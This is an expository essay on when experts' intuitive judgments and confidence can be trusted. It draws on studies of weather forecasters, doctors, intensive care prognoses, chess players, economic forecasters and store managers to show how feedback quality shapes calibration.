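A practical way to test whether an expert's cues are real is to see whether other people can use them. Researchers identified the signs that nurses in one neonatal unit used to recognise infections, confirmed them with nurses at a different hospital, and built a training programme around them. A few of the signs were the opposite of those that indicate infection in adults, so the nurses could not have learned these from general medical knowledge. The nurses had at first insisted that they couldn't put their knowledge into words.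 An expert who says this may still have the knowledge, but someone should be able to find out what it consists of.

Confidence can't replace these checks, as Kahneman's certainty about the officer candidates showed. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how consistent a person's information is, and bad information can also be consistent.

The second condition can also fall short, because even quick, clear feedback can mislead. This sometimes happens to doctors when their own treatment changes the outcome they observe.

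### Which professions do well

In *Competence in Experts*, James Shanteau (1992) grouped professions by how well their members had performed in earlier studies. The good performers included weather forecasters, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. The poor performers included clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, astrologers, student admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, parole officers, intelligence analysts and stockbrokers. Nurses, physicians and auditors had done well in some studies and badly in others.

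Shanteau traced the difference to the tasks. Experts in the professions that did well tend to judge physical things, which stay much the same over time. They face similar problems repeatedly, get feedback and have tools to help them. Most of the others have to predict what people will do in dissimilar cases, and often never learn the outcome.

These features usually occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them matter. A grain inspector judges a stable object, repeats the task constantly and can settle doubts with a laboratory test, while a parole officer has none of these advantages. The lists also rest on studies that used different standards. Researchers can check a weather forecaster against the rain, but they often have no independent fact against which to check a judge's sentence, so a poor rating may mean only that judges disagree with one another. The lists are a reasonable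 starting point for someone who knows nothing else about an expert, but not a good reason to overrule evidence about the particular task.

### Expertise that covers only some tasks

The professions with mixed records suggest that a whole profession is too large a unit to judge. Even one person can be skilled at a familiar task and unskilled at a closely related one. In their first study together, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked statisticians and experts on research methods, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many cases various experiments would need. When these experts relied on intuition, they gave wrong answers, although they knew the rules that would have produced the right ones. Their practice in calculating sample sizes had not taught them to estimate sample sizes by intuition.

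Winkler and Murphy asked the St. Louis forecasters for the probability of rain at particular points and also for the probability that rain would fall somewhere in the area, meaning at one or more of the 20 gauges. The forecasters had no regular practice at the second task. Their answers to it averaged 24%, but it rained somewhere in the area 33% of the time. On the same shifts, the same forecasters were almost free of bias on the familiar question about particular points.

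The forecasters could have spotted the mistake by logic alone. If it rains at any point, it rains in the area, so the chance of rain in the area can't be lower than the chance at the likeliest point. It should usually be higher, because rain might miss that point and fall on another. In 689 of the 771 sets, the forecasters gave the area the same figure as the likeliest of the five points they had judged individually. In 59 sets they gave it a lower figure, which can't be right. Yet in more than a fifth of the periods it rained at some gauges and not at others, so whether it rained in the area and whether it rained at a given point often had different answers.

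None of the forecasters had any evident reason to want dry weather in St. Louis. They seem to have given a number they were used to giving for a different question. Winkler and Murphy thought that some experience with feedback might correct the error, which is plausible, since the forecasters knew enough about the weather and lacked only practice in applying that knowledge. A client who asks a reliable expert a slightly different question from the usual one should expect this sort of mistake, and the expert may not notice that the question has changed.

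### Whether these conditions are enough to remove bias

Skill requires valid cues and a chance to learn them. These conditions make it possible to correct a bias, but they don't guarantee that anyone will. A person can also be unbiased without skill, like a forecaster who states the average frequency every day.

In the reverse case, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on experts, a forecaster has learned to judge the weather well but reports something else. Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Probability Forecasts*, found that about half of the 689 National Weather Service forecasters who returned a 1972 questionnaire were affected by how they thought the public would understand their probabilities. Some moved their forecasts closer to a plain yes or no, which makes a well-calibrated forecaster look overconfident. Others moved theirs toward the average frequency of rain for the season,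 which makes a well-calibrated forecaster look timid. More feedback about rain would not necessarily change either habit, because the forecasters were adjusting to their audience.

Bridge players can have good feedback and still not use it when predicting their own results. In *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013), competitive players predicted their results before each session and learned their actual results afterwards. They knew how their skill compared with other players' and remembered their past performance without bias, but their predictions were still overconfident.

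Keren studied a different judgment, which may explain why one group of players was so well calibrated about contracts while another was too hopeful about its own results. Players who overrate a contract bid too high and lose points, but they lose nothing by overrating how well they will do that evening, and may look forward to it more.

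## Check what the feedback shows: the case of doctors

A bridge player learns within minutes whether a contract succeeded, and nobody disputes the score. Doctors also see many cases, and medicine has plenty of valid cues, but doctors learn much less about how their judgments turned out.

Feedback can mislead doctors in four ways. It may come late, as when a doctor tells a patient that a lump is harmless and learns otherwise only years afterwards. It may cover only some cases, because patients who recover, move away or choose another doctor rarely report back. The doctor's action may change the outcome, so that a patient improves on a drug and nobody can tell whether the diagnosis was right. And people may disagree about what the outcome means, since how well a decision turns out doesn't always reflect how carefully it was made.

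Delay is the easiest fault to fix, because a doctor who writes down a probability today can check it whenever the outcome arrives. Even so, in *The urgent need for patients' diagnoses and outcome feedback*, a survey of German ambulance staff, 79% of those who thought the hospital's final diagnosis would help them wanted it as soon as possible. The other faults distort the record, so collecting more cases doesn't correct them.

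### Why experience can raise confidence without accuracy

In *Confidence in Judgment* (1978), the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth tried to explain why people stay confident in judgments that research has found to be poor. They noted that people rate their own judgment by the results of acting on it, but those results also depend on how common success is anyway and on what people do after making the choice. To separate these influences, people would need to know how the cases they turned down would have gone, and they usually never find out.

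Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants for 100 jobs, and 60% of the applicants would do well. The employer's interviews work no better than choosing at random, so 60 of the 100 recruits would succeed. The company then trains them well, and half of the 40 who would have failed succeed instead, bringing the total to 80.

| Group | Number | Would succeed untrained | Would succeed with training | What the employer sees |
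|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 100 | 60 | 80 | 80 successes, 20 failures |
| Rejected | 900 | 540 | 720 | Nothing |

The success rate with training is 80% in both groups, so the interviews contributed nothing. But the employer sees only the top row, which looks like the record of a good judge of people. In Einhorn and Hogarth's model, confidence depends on how often good and bad results occur and how much each matters to the person. If their effects simply add up, experience would lower this employer's confidence only if a failure mattered more than four times as much as a success.

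Keeping a record of forecasts would not expose the problem either. If the employer gives every recruit an 80% chance of success, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The employer may also believe that the rejected applicants had only a 20% chance, which is badly wrong, but will never see how those applicants would have done. Good calibration on cases that an expert selected is therefore no evidence that the expert selected well. Even if the employer chose worse than a lottery, so that only half the recruits would have succeeded without training, 75 out of 100 would do well after it.

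Where success is rare, the same gap in the feedback can make a good judge look bad. If 5 of every 100 start-ups succeed, an investor skilled enough to double that rate will still see 90 of every 100 investments fail.

The employer could find out whether the interviews work by hiring some rejected applicants at random and treating them like everyone else. Of 50 such people, about 40 would succeed. They need the same treatment because if the company trained only the people the employer had chosen, about 30 of the 50 would succeed, and the employer would credit the interviews with a 20-point advantage that came from the training.

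### Kind and wicked learning environments

Hogarth later called the conditions that produce this illusion "wicked" and those that prevent it "kind". *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) explains that feedback in a kind environment is accurate and plentiful and links each outcome to the judgment behind it, while feedback in a wicked environment is poor, misleading or missing.

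To tell kind environments from wicked ones, they compare the cases a person learns from with the cases the person will have to judge. An environment is kind if the two match apart from random differences, and wicked if they differ systematically. An employer who never sees how low scorers perform faces a systematic mismatch, as does one who gives every recruit an excellent mentor. So does an employer who learned to trust graduates of the local university and does not know that it has since lowered its admission standards.

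People can also make their own environment wicked. Hogarth and colleagues give the example of a manager who drops a new process after an early bad result and so never learns whether it would have worked. Similarly, a doctor who stops prescribing a drug after two bad reactions never learns how later patients would have responded. Undue pessimism about a drug is therefore harder to correct than undue optimism, because an optimistic doctor keeps prescribing it and sees more results.

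Their most vivid case comes from the medical author Lewis Thomas. Early in the twentieth century, a physician at a New York hospital was famous for diagnosing typhoid fever before anyone else could. He believed that the tongue showed the most important signs, so he felt each patient's tongue and then predicted typhoid. He was always right, because he was carrying the disease from one patient to the next on his hands. He got plenty of clear feedback, and all of it confirmed his predictions. He could have discovered his mistake only by comparing his patients with similar ones whose tongues he had not touched.

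According to Hogarth and colleagues, a kind environment is necessary for accurate intuition but not sufficient. The amateur bridge players had one and were still overconfident. The distinction between kind and wicked environments helps in deciding what to fix. If an expert errs in a kind environment, the problem is how the expert uses the information, and training may help. In a wicked environment, someone has to change the information first.

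### Which patients get an X-ray

Doctors who treat coughs get selective feedback about pneumonia, because they order chest X-rays for only some of their patients. Suppose a doctor X-rays only patients with a fever. Every case of pneumonia she finds will be in a patient with a fever, even if many patients without a fever also had the disease. Her experience will seem to confirm that fever is the sign to look for, so she will keep ordering X-rays in the same way.

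In *Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic*, Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski (1981) looked for this problem among real patients. They examined the attributes associated with all pneumonia cases, including those that doctors' own X-ray orders would have missed. They concluded that doctors may keep ordering X-rays inefficiently because their imperfect choices about whom to X-ray give them incomplete feedback.

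Selection can also make a disease seem more common than it is. If 30 of 1,000 coughing patients have pneumonia, and a doctor X-rays the 100 who look worst and finds 20 cases, then 20% of the patients she X-rays have pneumonia, compared with only 3% of all the coughing patients she sees. Most of the ten patients she missed will recover or go elsewhere.

*Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 1981) reported that physicians at an outpatient clinic overestimated the probability of pneumonia. But they responded sensibly to how informative the presence or absence of each symptom was, and they appeared to use the base rate correctly. They had apparently learned which patients were more likely to have pneumonia without learning how likely it was. In the terms of the Brier score, their discrimination could have been good even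 though their calibration was poor.

In *Physicians' Misunderstanding of Normal Findings*, a follow-up on patients with acute cough, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead also found that clinicians misused normal findings that should have reassured them. One explanation the researchers considered is that patients talk about what is wrong with them, not what is fine.

### How far doctors overestimate disease

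The largest overestimates come from a survey by Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*. They gave 553 American primary care practitioners, mostly physicians, short descriptions of four patients and asked them to estimate each patient's probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians worked out the right answers from published research.

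| Condition | Before the test: evidence | Before the test: median estimate | After a positive: evidence | After a positive: median estimate | After a negative: evidence | After a negative: median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42% | 80% | 46–65% | 95% | 10–19% | 50% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 3–9% | 50% | under 0.05% | 5% |
| Blocked blood flow to the heart | 1–4.4% | 10% | 2–11% | 70% | 0.43–2.5% | 5% |
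| Urinary tract infection | 0–1% | 20% | 0–8.3% | 80% | 0–0.11% | 5% |

Much of the error was in the practitioners' estimates before any test. In the urinary case, their answers implied that a positive culture multiplies the odds of infection by nine, which is correct. But that multiplication raises a starting estimate of 1% to 8.3% and one of 20% to 69%, so a practitioner who starts too high ends too high even after interpreting the test correctly. With other tests, the practitioners also misjudged the result. They gave a positive exercise test for heart disease about eight to ten times the weight it deserved, and the typical practitioner gave a clear mammogram no weight, which fits the earlier finding about normal results.

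The doctors did no better when the question supplied all the numbers. It described a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people, and asked how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease. The median answer was 95%. The correct answer is about 2%, because about 50 healthy people test positive for each person who is ill.

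Experience made little difference to accuracy. The residents, doctors still in specialist training, had practised for a median of 1.5 years, and the other practitioners for 11. Fully trained physicians were somewhat closer than residents to the correct initial chance of breast cancer (a median estimate of 2% against 5%) but further off on pneumonia (85% against 80%). In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 family physicians in Istanbul also overestimated the probability of disease in all six cases they considered.

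Faulty feedback could keep such errors going. In Morgan and colleagues' study, almost all practitioners would have given antibiotics after an X-ray that showed pneumonia, and 73% would have done so after one that did not. Once a patient has taken antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether she had pneumonia, and her recovery looks like proof that the doctor was right to treat her.

The survey did not test that explanation, and there are others. Many respondents worked in academic hospitals, where patients tend to be sicker. One told the researchers that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine", so some of the estimates may reflect readiness to treat more than belief about frequency. A doctor can reasonably treat an infection that is only 30% likely if missing it would be dangerous. Christensen-Szalanski's *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* found that most physicians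 acted as if they had a cut-off probability for pneumonia, though the cut-off varied widely among them. But a patient deciding whether to have a biopsy needs the actual probability, and 50% is far too high when the evidence supports 3% to 9%.

### Outcomes that doctors dispute

One remedy is to show doctors what happened to their patients. In *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department*, Butler, Taft and colleagues (2024) built a tool that compares a clinician's first diagnosis with the X-ray report and the diagnosis at discharge. In the hospital's records, only 26% of patients diagnosed with pneumonia in the emergency department still had that diagnosis at discharge. The X-ray report supported the diagnosis in 65% of cases.

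The gap between 26% and 65% suggests why clinicians might dispute such figures. The researchers treated the discharge diagnosis as an imperfect standard, and the 11 clinicians they interviewed had reactions ranging from complete trust in the measure to deep scepticism. One pointed out that the notes recorded only "possible pneumonia", not a firm diagnosis. That objection is fair, but anyone who dislikes their score could make it. A stated probability, like a rain forecaster's, would have left less room for argument.

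Feedback from senior colleagues has a different problem, because their opinion of a decision can depend on how it turned out. In the experiment reported in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervising doctors scored residents' diagnostic performance in written cases. They gave an average of 5.25 when the patient did badly and 6.26 when the patient did well, so residents who learn from such scores are getting feedback that partly reflects luck.

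### Whether doctors know when they are right

A doctor who is often wrong can still be safe if they know when to ask for help. Stuart Oskamp's 1965 experiment is the classic evidence that extra information can weaken this ability. Oskamp gave 32 people, eight of them practising clinical psychologists, a real patient's life story in four instalments. After each one, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about the patient and stated how sure they were. From the first instalment to the last, average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, but accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%. Guessing would have produced 20%. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* uses the experiment to introduce overconfidence.

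The result fits Kahneman and Klein's point that confidence depends on how coherent the information is. A fuller life story is easier to picture, whether or not it helps answer the questions. But everyone judged the same patient, so we can't tell from this experiment how often extra detail is useless. A blood test, for example, also adds detail, and it may well improve the diagnosis.

More training doesn't reliably help doctors recognise their mistakes. In *Do physicians know when their diagnoses are correct?*, Friedman, Gatti and colleagues (2005) gave detailed case summaries to senior medical students, senior residents and faculty physicians at three academic medical centres. The faculty had finished their residencies at least two years earlier, according to *You think the diagnosis is correct* in Today's Hospitalist, but they were no better than the residents at judging whether they were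 right. Doubting a correct diagnosis was a more common mistake than trusting a wrong one. In *Physicians' diagnostic accuracy, confidence, and resource requests*, another experiment with written cases, Meyer, Payne, Meeks and colleagues (2013) found that physicians generally overestimated their ability on both straightforward and complex cases.

The evidence from dermatology is more hopeful, at least for the early years. In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, students, residents and board-certified dermatologists diagnosed skin conditions from images, and the researchers checked their diagnoses against biopsies. The students were less confident than the certified dermatologists, but they were right so much less often that they were the most overconfident group. But this may only be the usual overconfidence on hard questions, since the same images are harder for students.

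### Prognosis in intensive care

Doctors have done much better at predicting who will survive intensive care. Winkler and Poses (1993), in *Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit*, collected survival probabilities for real patients from four groups of physicians with different amounts of experience. All four groups were reasonably well calibrated. The most experienced group did best overall, mainly because they were better at separating patients who would live from those who would die. Averaging several physicians' probabilities for a patient improved the forecasts further.

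The feedback probably helps. Survival is a clear outcome, and the unit's staff usually learn it for every patient, including those they expected to do well. After seeing a patient with a cough, a doctor often hears nothing more.

Other studies of hospital patients are less consistent. *Nurses and Physicians in a Medical Admission Unit Can Accurately Predict Mortality* found acceptable calibration among doctors with at least five years' experience but not among the least experienced, though the groups were small. When a doctor and a nurse independently gave risks within five percentage points of each other, their estimates were almost perfectly calibrated. Staff in *Forecasting Survival in the Medical Intensive Care Unit* distinguished fairly well between patients who lived and those who died, but consistently underestimated survival. *Physicians' ability to predict hospital mortality in acutely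 deteriorating patients* (Ramos, Dias and Forte, 2018) found that expertise made no difference across 2,374 referrals to intensive care in Brazil. Those doctors chose among three broad prognoses instead of stating probabilities, and did so at referral, when they may have known less about the patient.

### Predictions that help to bring about a death

Intensive care doctors can appear well calibrated even when their forecasts are wrong, because they may stop treating patients they expect to die. Imagine 100 patients, 30 of whom would survive with full treatment. Their doctor gives each of them a 6% chance and withdraws life support from 80, who die. If the remaining 20 are typical of the group, about six survive. The 6% forecast appears accurate, although the patients' true chance with treatment was 30%.

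Rocker, Cook and colleagues (2004), in *Clinician predictions of intensive care unit mortality*, followed 851 patients on ventilators in 15 hospitals. At some point, doctors gave 40% of them less than a 10% chance of surviving the unit, and 36% of the 851 patients died there. Doctors withdrew ventilation, dialysis and drugs that support blood pressure more often after such a prediction. The prediction was also more strongly associated with death than severity of illness was.

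Physicians may simply have noticed signs that the severity scores left out. But nurses' predictions of the same kind did not independently predict death, and the physicians' predictions mattered more for patients whose organs were in better condition. Both findings suggest that this explanation is incomplete, though neither is conclusive. Nurses, for example, may just be worse at spotting hopeless cases.

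In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) had at least three experts review each comatose patient and estimate the chance of recovery if treatment had continued. According to HealthDay's *Study looks at recovery potential in comatose patients* (2025), the study covered 2,391 patients at one medical centre, and the experts gave most of those who died after doctors withdrew life support at least a 1% chance of recovery, which is a low threshold. The experts' estimates may also contain the same bias, because their experience came from a setting where many such patients never got the chance to recover.

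A better comparison uses places where doctors do not withdraw life support. *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome* (2025) matched cardiac arrest patients in these places with similar patients in places that allow withdrawal. The risk of a self-fulfilling prediction was negligible for patients with at least two of the signs that European guidelines treat as predicting a poor outcome. Among patients whose prognosis was unclear, withdrawal was associated with a lower chance of a good recovery. Doctors' pessimism was therefore most likely to lead to avoidable deaths when they lacked strong valid cues and had to rely on their own impression.

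### A trial of better feedback

Few researchers have given clinicians complete feedback and then measured their calibration, but one randomized trial did so with beginners. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (2023), Staal, Katarya and colleagues asked 125 Dutch medical interns to diagnose 20 chest X-rays. One group got no feedback, another learned only whether each answer was right, and a third got the correct diagnosis with an explanation. The researchers then gave every group ten new X-rays to diagnose without feedback, and 116 interns finished.

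| Feedback | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 57% |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 64% |
| Correct diagnosis and explanation | 68% | 64% |

Feedback made the interns much more accurate, and their average overconfidence of eight points disappeared. Adding explanations improved accuracy little more than just telling the interns whether they were right. Confidence also tracked accuracy a little more closely in the groups that had feedback, but the relationship was weak in every group, and feedback did not improve it on difficult cases, of which the test included only two. Staal and colleagues could not tell whether the interns had become better judges of themselves or just better at reading X-rays.

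The researchers had created a kind environment. They confirmed every diagnosis with a CT scan, showed the interns the answer at once and left out no cases, and the interns' decisions could not affect any patient. The trial is good evidence that beginners can learn quickly under these conditions. An experienced doctor has seen far more cases than these interns but, with the usual feedback from a clinic, may never have learned the correct diagnosis in 20 consecutive cases.

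## Check each kind of judgment separately: chess players and economic forecasters

Chess players get nearly all the feedback that the doctors lacked. A game ends in a win, a draw or a loss within hours, the players can replay every move, and each result changes a public rating. Yet a player can judge moves well and still overestimate their own strength. Similarly, economic forecasters' performance differs between near and distant forecasts. A good record on one kind of judgment is therefore weak evidence about another, even when both concern the same subject.

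Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which players gain points by doing better than their rating predicts and lose points by doing worse. An average tournament player has about 1500 points, masters have at least 2200, and most grandmasters have more than 2500.

### Looking for the flaw in one's own plan

A chess player who plans a move assumes that the opponent has no strong reply. Testing the plan means looking for that reply, and people are often bad at this kind of search. In a well-known puzzle, an experimenter says the numbers 2-4-6 follow a rule. People guess that the rule is ascending even numbers and try 10-12-14, which fits. The real rule is any ascending numbers, and they could discover their mistake by trying a series their guess rules out, such as 3-5-7.

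Cowley and Byrne (2004), in *Chess Masters' Hypothesis Testing*, examined whether chess skill makes people better at refuting their own ideas. They gave five masters and five experienced novices three evenly balanced positions. The players thought aloud for up to three minutes per position, then said whether each line of play they had considered would turn out well or badly for them. Evaluations by the chess program Fritz 8 served as the correct answers.

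The masters correctly judged an average of 3.2 lines to be bad for them, and the novices 1.2. The novices more often mistook a bad line for a good one (2.6 times against 1.6), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Masters may find more refutations because they see further ahead, so the direction of their mistakes is a better guide to bias. When the masters disagreed with the program, they were too optimistic about 3.4 lines on average and too pessimistic about 1.8. The novices were too optimistic about 5 and too pessimistic about 1.2. About 65% of the masters' errors were therefore optimistic, compared with 81% of the novices', so skill seems to have reduced the bias without removing it.

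This evidence is thin. It comes from ten people and only half of the lines they considered, because players often skipped moves when thinking aloud and the researchers could not score those lines. Even the difference in refutations is significant at the usual level only on a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that novices do better.

### When a familiar solution hides a better one

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, gave stronger players a position with two ways to win. The smothered mate, a trick that every serious player learns, took five moves. A less familiar solution took three. The researchers asked for the shortest win and set no time limit. Players who missed the three-move win then saw a nearly identical position, with one bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked.

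| Players | Found the shorter win | Found it once the familiar win was gone | Other experts' guess for the first position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 100% | Not tested | Not asked |
| International masters | 50% | 100% | 86% |
| Masters | 18% | 100% | 74% |
| Candidate masters | 0% | 100% | 59% |

All these players could find the three-move win, but many missed it because they saw the familiar smothered mate first. Of the players rated around 1900 who saw only the altered position, 63% found the three-move win. International masters, rated more than 500 points higher, did no better than that when the smothered mate was available.

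Every player noticed the smothered mate and then looked for something shorter. Those who failed searched for about as long as those who succeeded, typically under ten seconds, so laziness doesn't explain the failures. In a later study of players' eye movements, *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010), the first idea kept drawing players' attention to information that fitted it, even when they believed they were looking for alternatives.

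Stronger players were less prone to the effect, but the effect also depended on how hard the better move was to find. On an easier problem, all the candidate masters found the best move, while some average players missed it because of the familiar one. On a harder problem about long-term plans, one of the five grandmasters and all seven of the other players failed. Greater skill may therefore protect people only up to a certain level of difficulty, beyond which even the best players can make the same mistake.

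The result of a chess game can reveal moves that were bad enough to lose, but it doesn't reveal every move that was worse than an alternative. A player who wins with a smothered mate, for example, has no reason to suspect that there was a faster win.

The last column of the table shows errors in a different judgment, predicting what other players will find. Bilalić and colleagues showed 12 experts both solutions and asked how many players at each level would find the shorter one. The experts greatly overestimated their colleagues, and one said that no master would miss it. Having already seen the answer probably made it look easy. Chess players constantly learn whether their own moves work, but they rarely have to predict what other people will overlook. A strong player who writes puzzles or trains beginners may need to practice that separately.

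### How good players think they are

Players also get exact feedback about their own strength. Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) studied whether players believe it in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*. They surveyed 3,388 rated players from 22 countries, with an average of 18.8 years of tournament play. According to Workplace Insight's *Accurate feedback doesn't necessarily dent people's overconfidence*, players reported their current rating, estimated their "true" ability and predicted their results in imaginary ten-game matches. On average, they put their ability 89 points above their rating.

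The Elo formula converts a rating difference into an expected score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. Two equal players each expect 0.5 per game. A lead of 89 points gives 0.625, so a player who really was 89 points better than an opponent with the same official rating would expect to score 6.25 out of 10. The researchers describe this ratio of about 5 to 3 as nearly 2 to 1. In *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, Patrick Heck told APS Observer that he would not feel good about facing an opponent rated 89 points above him.

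The players have a possible defence. A rating summarises past results, so it lags behind the ability of anyone who is improving. A ten-year-old who has had a good year of lessons may well play 89 points above their rating. "True ability" could also mean how well someone plays on a good day.

A year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the level they claimed. If every claim had been right, and everyone had played enough games for the ratings to catch up, about half the players would have been at or above their claimed level at any given time.

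But many players may not have played enough games for their ratings to catch up with their ability. In a common version of the system, one game can change a rating by at most 20 points. A player whose rating is 89 points too low gains only about 2.5 points per game at first and needs roughly 24 games to close half the gap. Someone who plays 20 tournament games a year could be right about their ability and still fall well short after a year, so the 11.3% figure overstates how many of the claims were wrong.

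Predictions about a tournament about to start are a fairer test, because an underrated player should do well in it. Park and Santos-Pinto (2010) asked chess and poker players for such predictions, and *Unskilled and optimistic* reports that both groups expected better results than they got. Heck and colleagues also found signs of overconfidence in every demographic group they examined, so fast-improving children can't be the whole explanation. Some of the 89 points may reflect reasonable hope, especially among the young, but most adults with two decades of tournaments behind them are probably overrating themselves.

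### Why the best players know their strength

The lowest-rated chess players overestimated themselves most, while the top-rated players judged their own ability accurately. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering facts don't dent positive self-assessments* calls this perhaps the strongest evidence yet for the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that the least skilled people overrate themselves most. David Dunning's explanation is that people who lack expertise also lack the means to see what they are missing.

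That explanation fits chess less well than it fits a quiz without feedback. A weak player can know that their rating is 1300 without being able to recognise a good move, so to be overconfident they have to believe that the rating understates their ability. Lack of skill could still contribute if weaker players blame their defeats on careless slips and don't realise that such slips are typical of their play, but nobody has shown that they do this.

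Skill might have little to do with it. Top players play often, which keeps their ratings up to date, and many have stopped improving, so they have no reason to expect a higher rating. A low rating is also more likely than a high one to reflect a run of bad luck, though this matters less for ratings than for scores on a short quiz. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since players who are honest about their weaknesses may work on them and reach the top, while those who blame bad luck don't improve.

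To choose between these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same players for many years and check whether they judged their own strength more accurately as they improved. It is reasonable to trust a grandmaster's estimate of their own strength more than a club player's, but it is too early to conclude that chess training teaches self-knowledge.

As with the bridge players, the difference between judging moves and judging oneself may arise because a player can lose the game by overrating a move but faces no penalty for overrating their own ability in a survey.

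### Economic forecasts, near and far

Every quarter since 1968, economists have predicted figures such as growth and inflation for the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs. For some figures, they give a probability for each of several ranges, such as growth of 1% to 2% or 2% to 3%. Official statistics later show which range was right, so these economists get regular numerical feedback.

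Campbell and Moore analysed 16,559 of these forecasts in *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*. According to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), the economists were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time. They showed little sign of optimism, according to Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024), so the problem was overprecision.

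More experienced forecasters were right more often, but they were also more confident, which offset the gain in accuracy. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* reports that this often happens with experts, as it did with the information technology professionals.

The 16,559 forecasts are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Dozens of economists predict the same growth figure each year, and when a recession surprises one of them, it usually surprises the rest. The forecasts therefore provide far fewer independent tests than a similar number of rain forecasts for different towns and days.

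The average also combines forecasts for the next few months with forecasts for the following year. Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed separated them in *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), using surveys from 1982 to 2022. Del Negro divided each forecast's squared error by the variance implied by the forecaster's own probabilities. This ratio should average 1 for forecasters who know how uncertain they are, more than 1 for the overconfident and less than 1 for the underconfident.

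One to two years ahead, the ratio was between two and four, so typical errors were 1.4 to 2 times as large as the forecasters expected. If errors follow a bell curve, a range they thought 90% likely to contain the truth would contain it only about 60% to 75% of the time. Less than a year ahead, the ratio was below 1, so the same economists were slightly less confident than they should have been.

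Overconfidence was statistically clear only for growth forecasts, and only at horizons of more than six quarters. The margin of error for inflation forecasts always included a ratio of 1. The long-range result also depends heavily on how researchers turn a few probabilities into a full distribution.

The two analyses don't fit together perfectly, since it is hard to see how forecasters who are too cautious at short range could be wrong in a third of the cases where they feel certain. Different scoring methods may explain part of the mismatch. If an economist puts 100% on growth of 2% to 3% and the figure is 3.1%, the first method counts the forecast as a miss, while a calculation based on squared errors counts it as a small mistake. People who round their probabilities up to 100% will therefore look worse on the first measure than on the second.

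In the fourth quarter, forecasting this year's growth is also much easier than forecasting next year's, because most of the year is over and the economist has already seen data for part of it. An economist who forecasts next year's growth every year for 20 years sees only about 20 outcomes, and perhaps two of them include a severe shock. A long calm period can teach the economist to expect more calm. Forecasters' stated uncertainty about growth fell as the economy became steadier after the 1980s and rose after the 2008 recession, which suggests that they were learning from what they had seen. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) makes a similar point, that people underestimate how much conditions can change over long periods.

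Forecasters may also trust their own information too much. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, found that forecasters revise their forecasts by more than the news justifies. Overconfidence would produce this pattern, and Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025) give a similar explanation in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*. But Broer and Kohlhas point out that the excessive revisions could also be strategic, with forecasters publishing something other than what they believe.

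People who use these forecasts should check calibration separately at each horizon. An economist's good record for the next quarter doesn't justify accepting a narrow range for the year after next.

### How managers lose their feedback

People can also receive feedback and then forget it. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2023), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied the managers of a chain of food and drink stores. Every quarter, the company ranked all its managers, sent them the full table and paid them a bonus that depended on their rank. The typical bonus was 22% of a quarter's base salary, so managers had good reason to take note of their rank.

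Late in 2015, the researchers asked managers which fifth of the next ranking they would land in and offered about $22 for a correct answer. They compared these predictions with those of a statistical model based on each manager's past ranks. Of the 77 managers with a long enough record, 48% predicted a better result than the model did, and 21% predicted a worse one.

About 35% of predictions were correct, both among managers with less than two years in the job and among those with more. The experienced managers were not measurably less overconfident either. If managers were overconfident only because they started out too optimistic, a few years of seeing their rankings should have corrected that.

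The researchers also asked managers to recall their rank from a table they had received about two months earlier, and paid $1.50 for an answer within ten places. Of those who answered, 56% remembered a rank that was too good by more than ten places, and 24% remembered one that was too bad. Managers who had done very well remembered accurately. Managers in the middle of the ranking had room to err either way but mostly erred upward, whereas ordinary forgetting would push errors in both directions.

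Among managers with similar actual results, those who remembered doing better than they had were about 20 percentage points more likely to make an overconfident prediction. Managers' predictions were also more closely related to the rank they remembered than to the rank they had earned.

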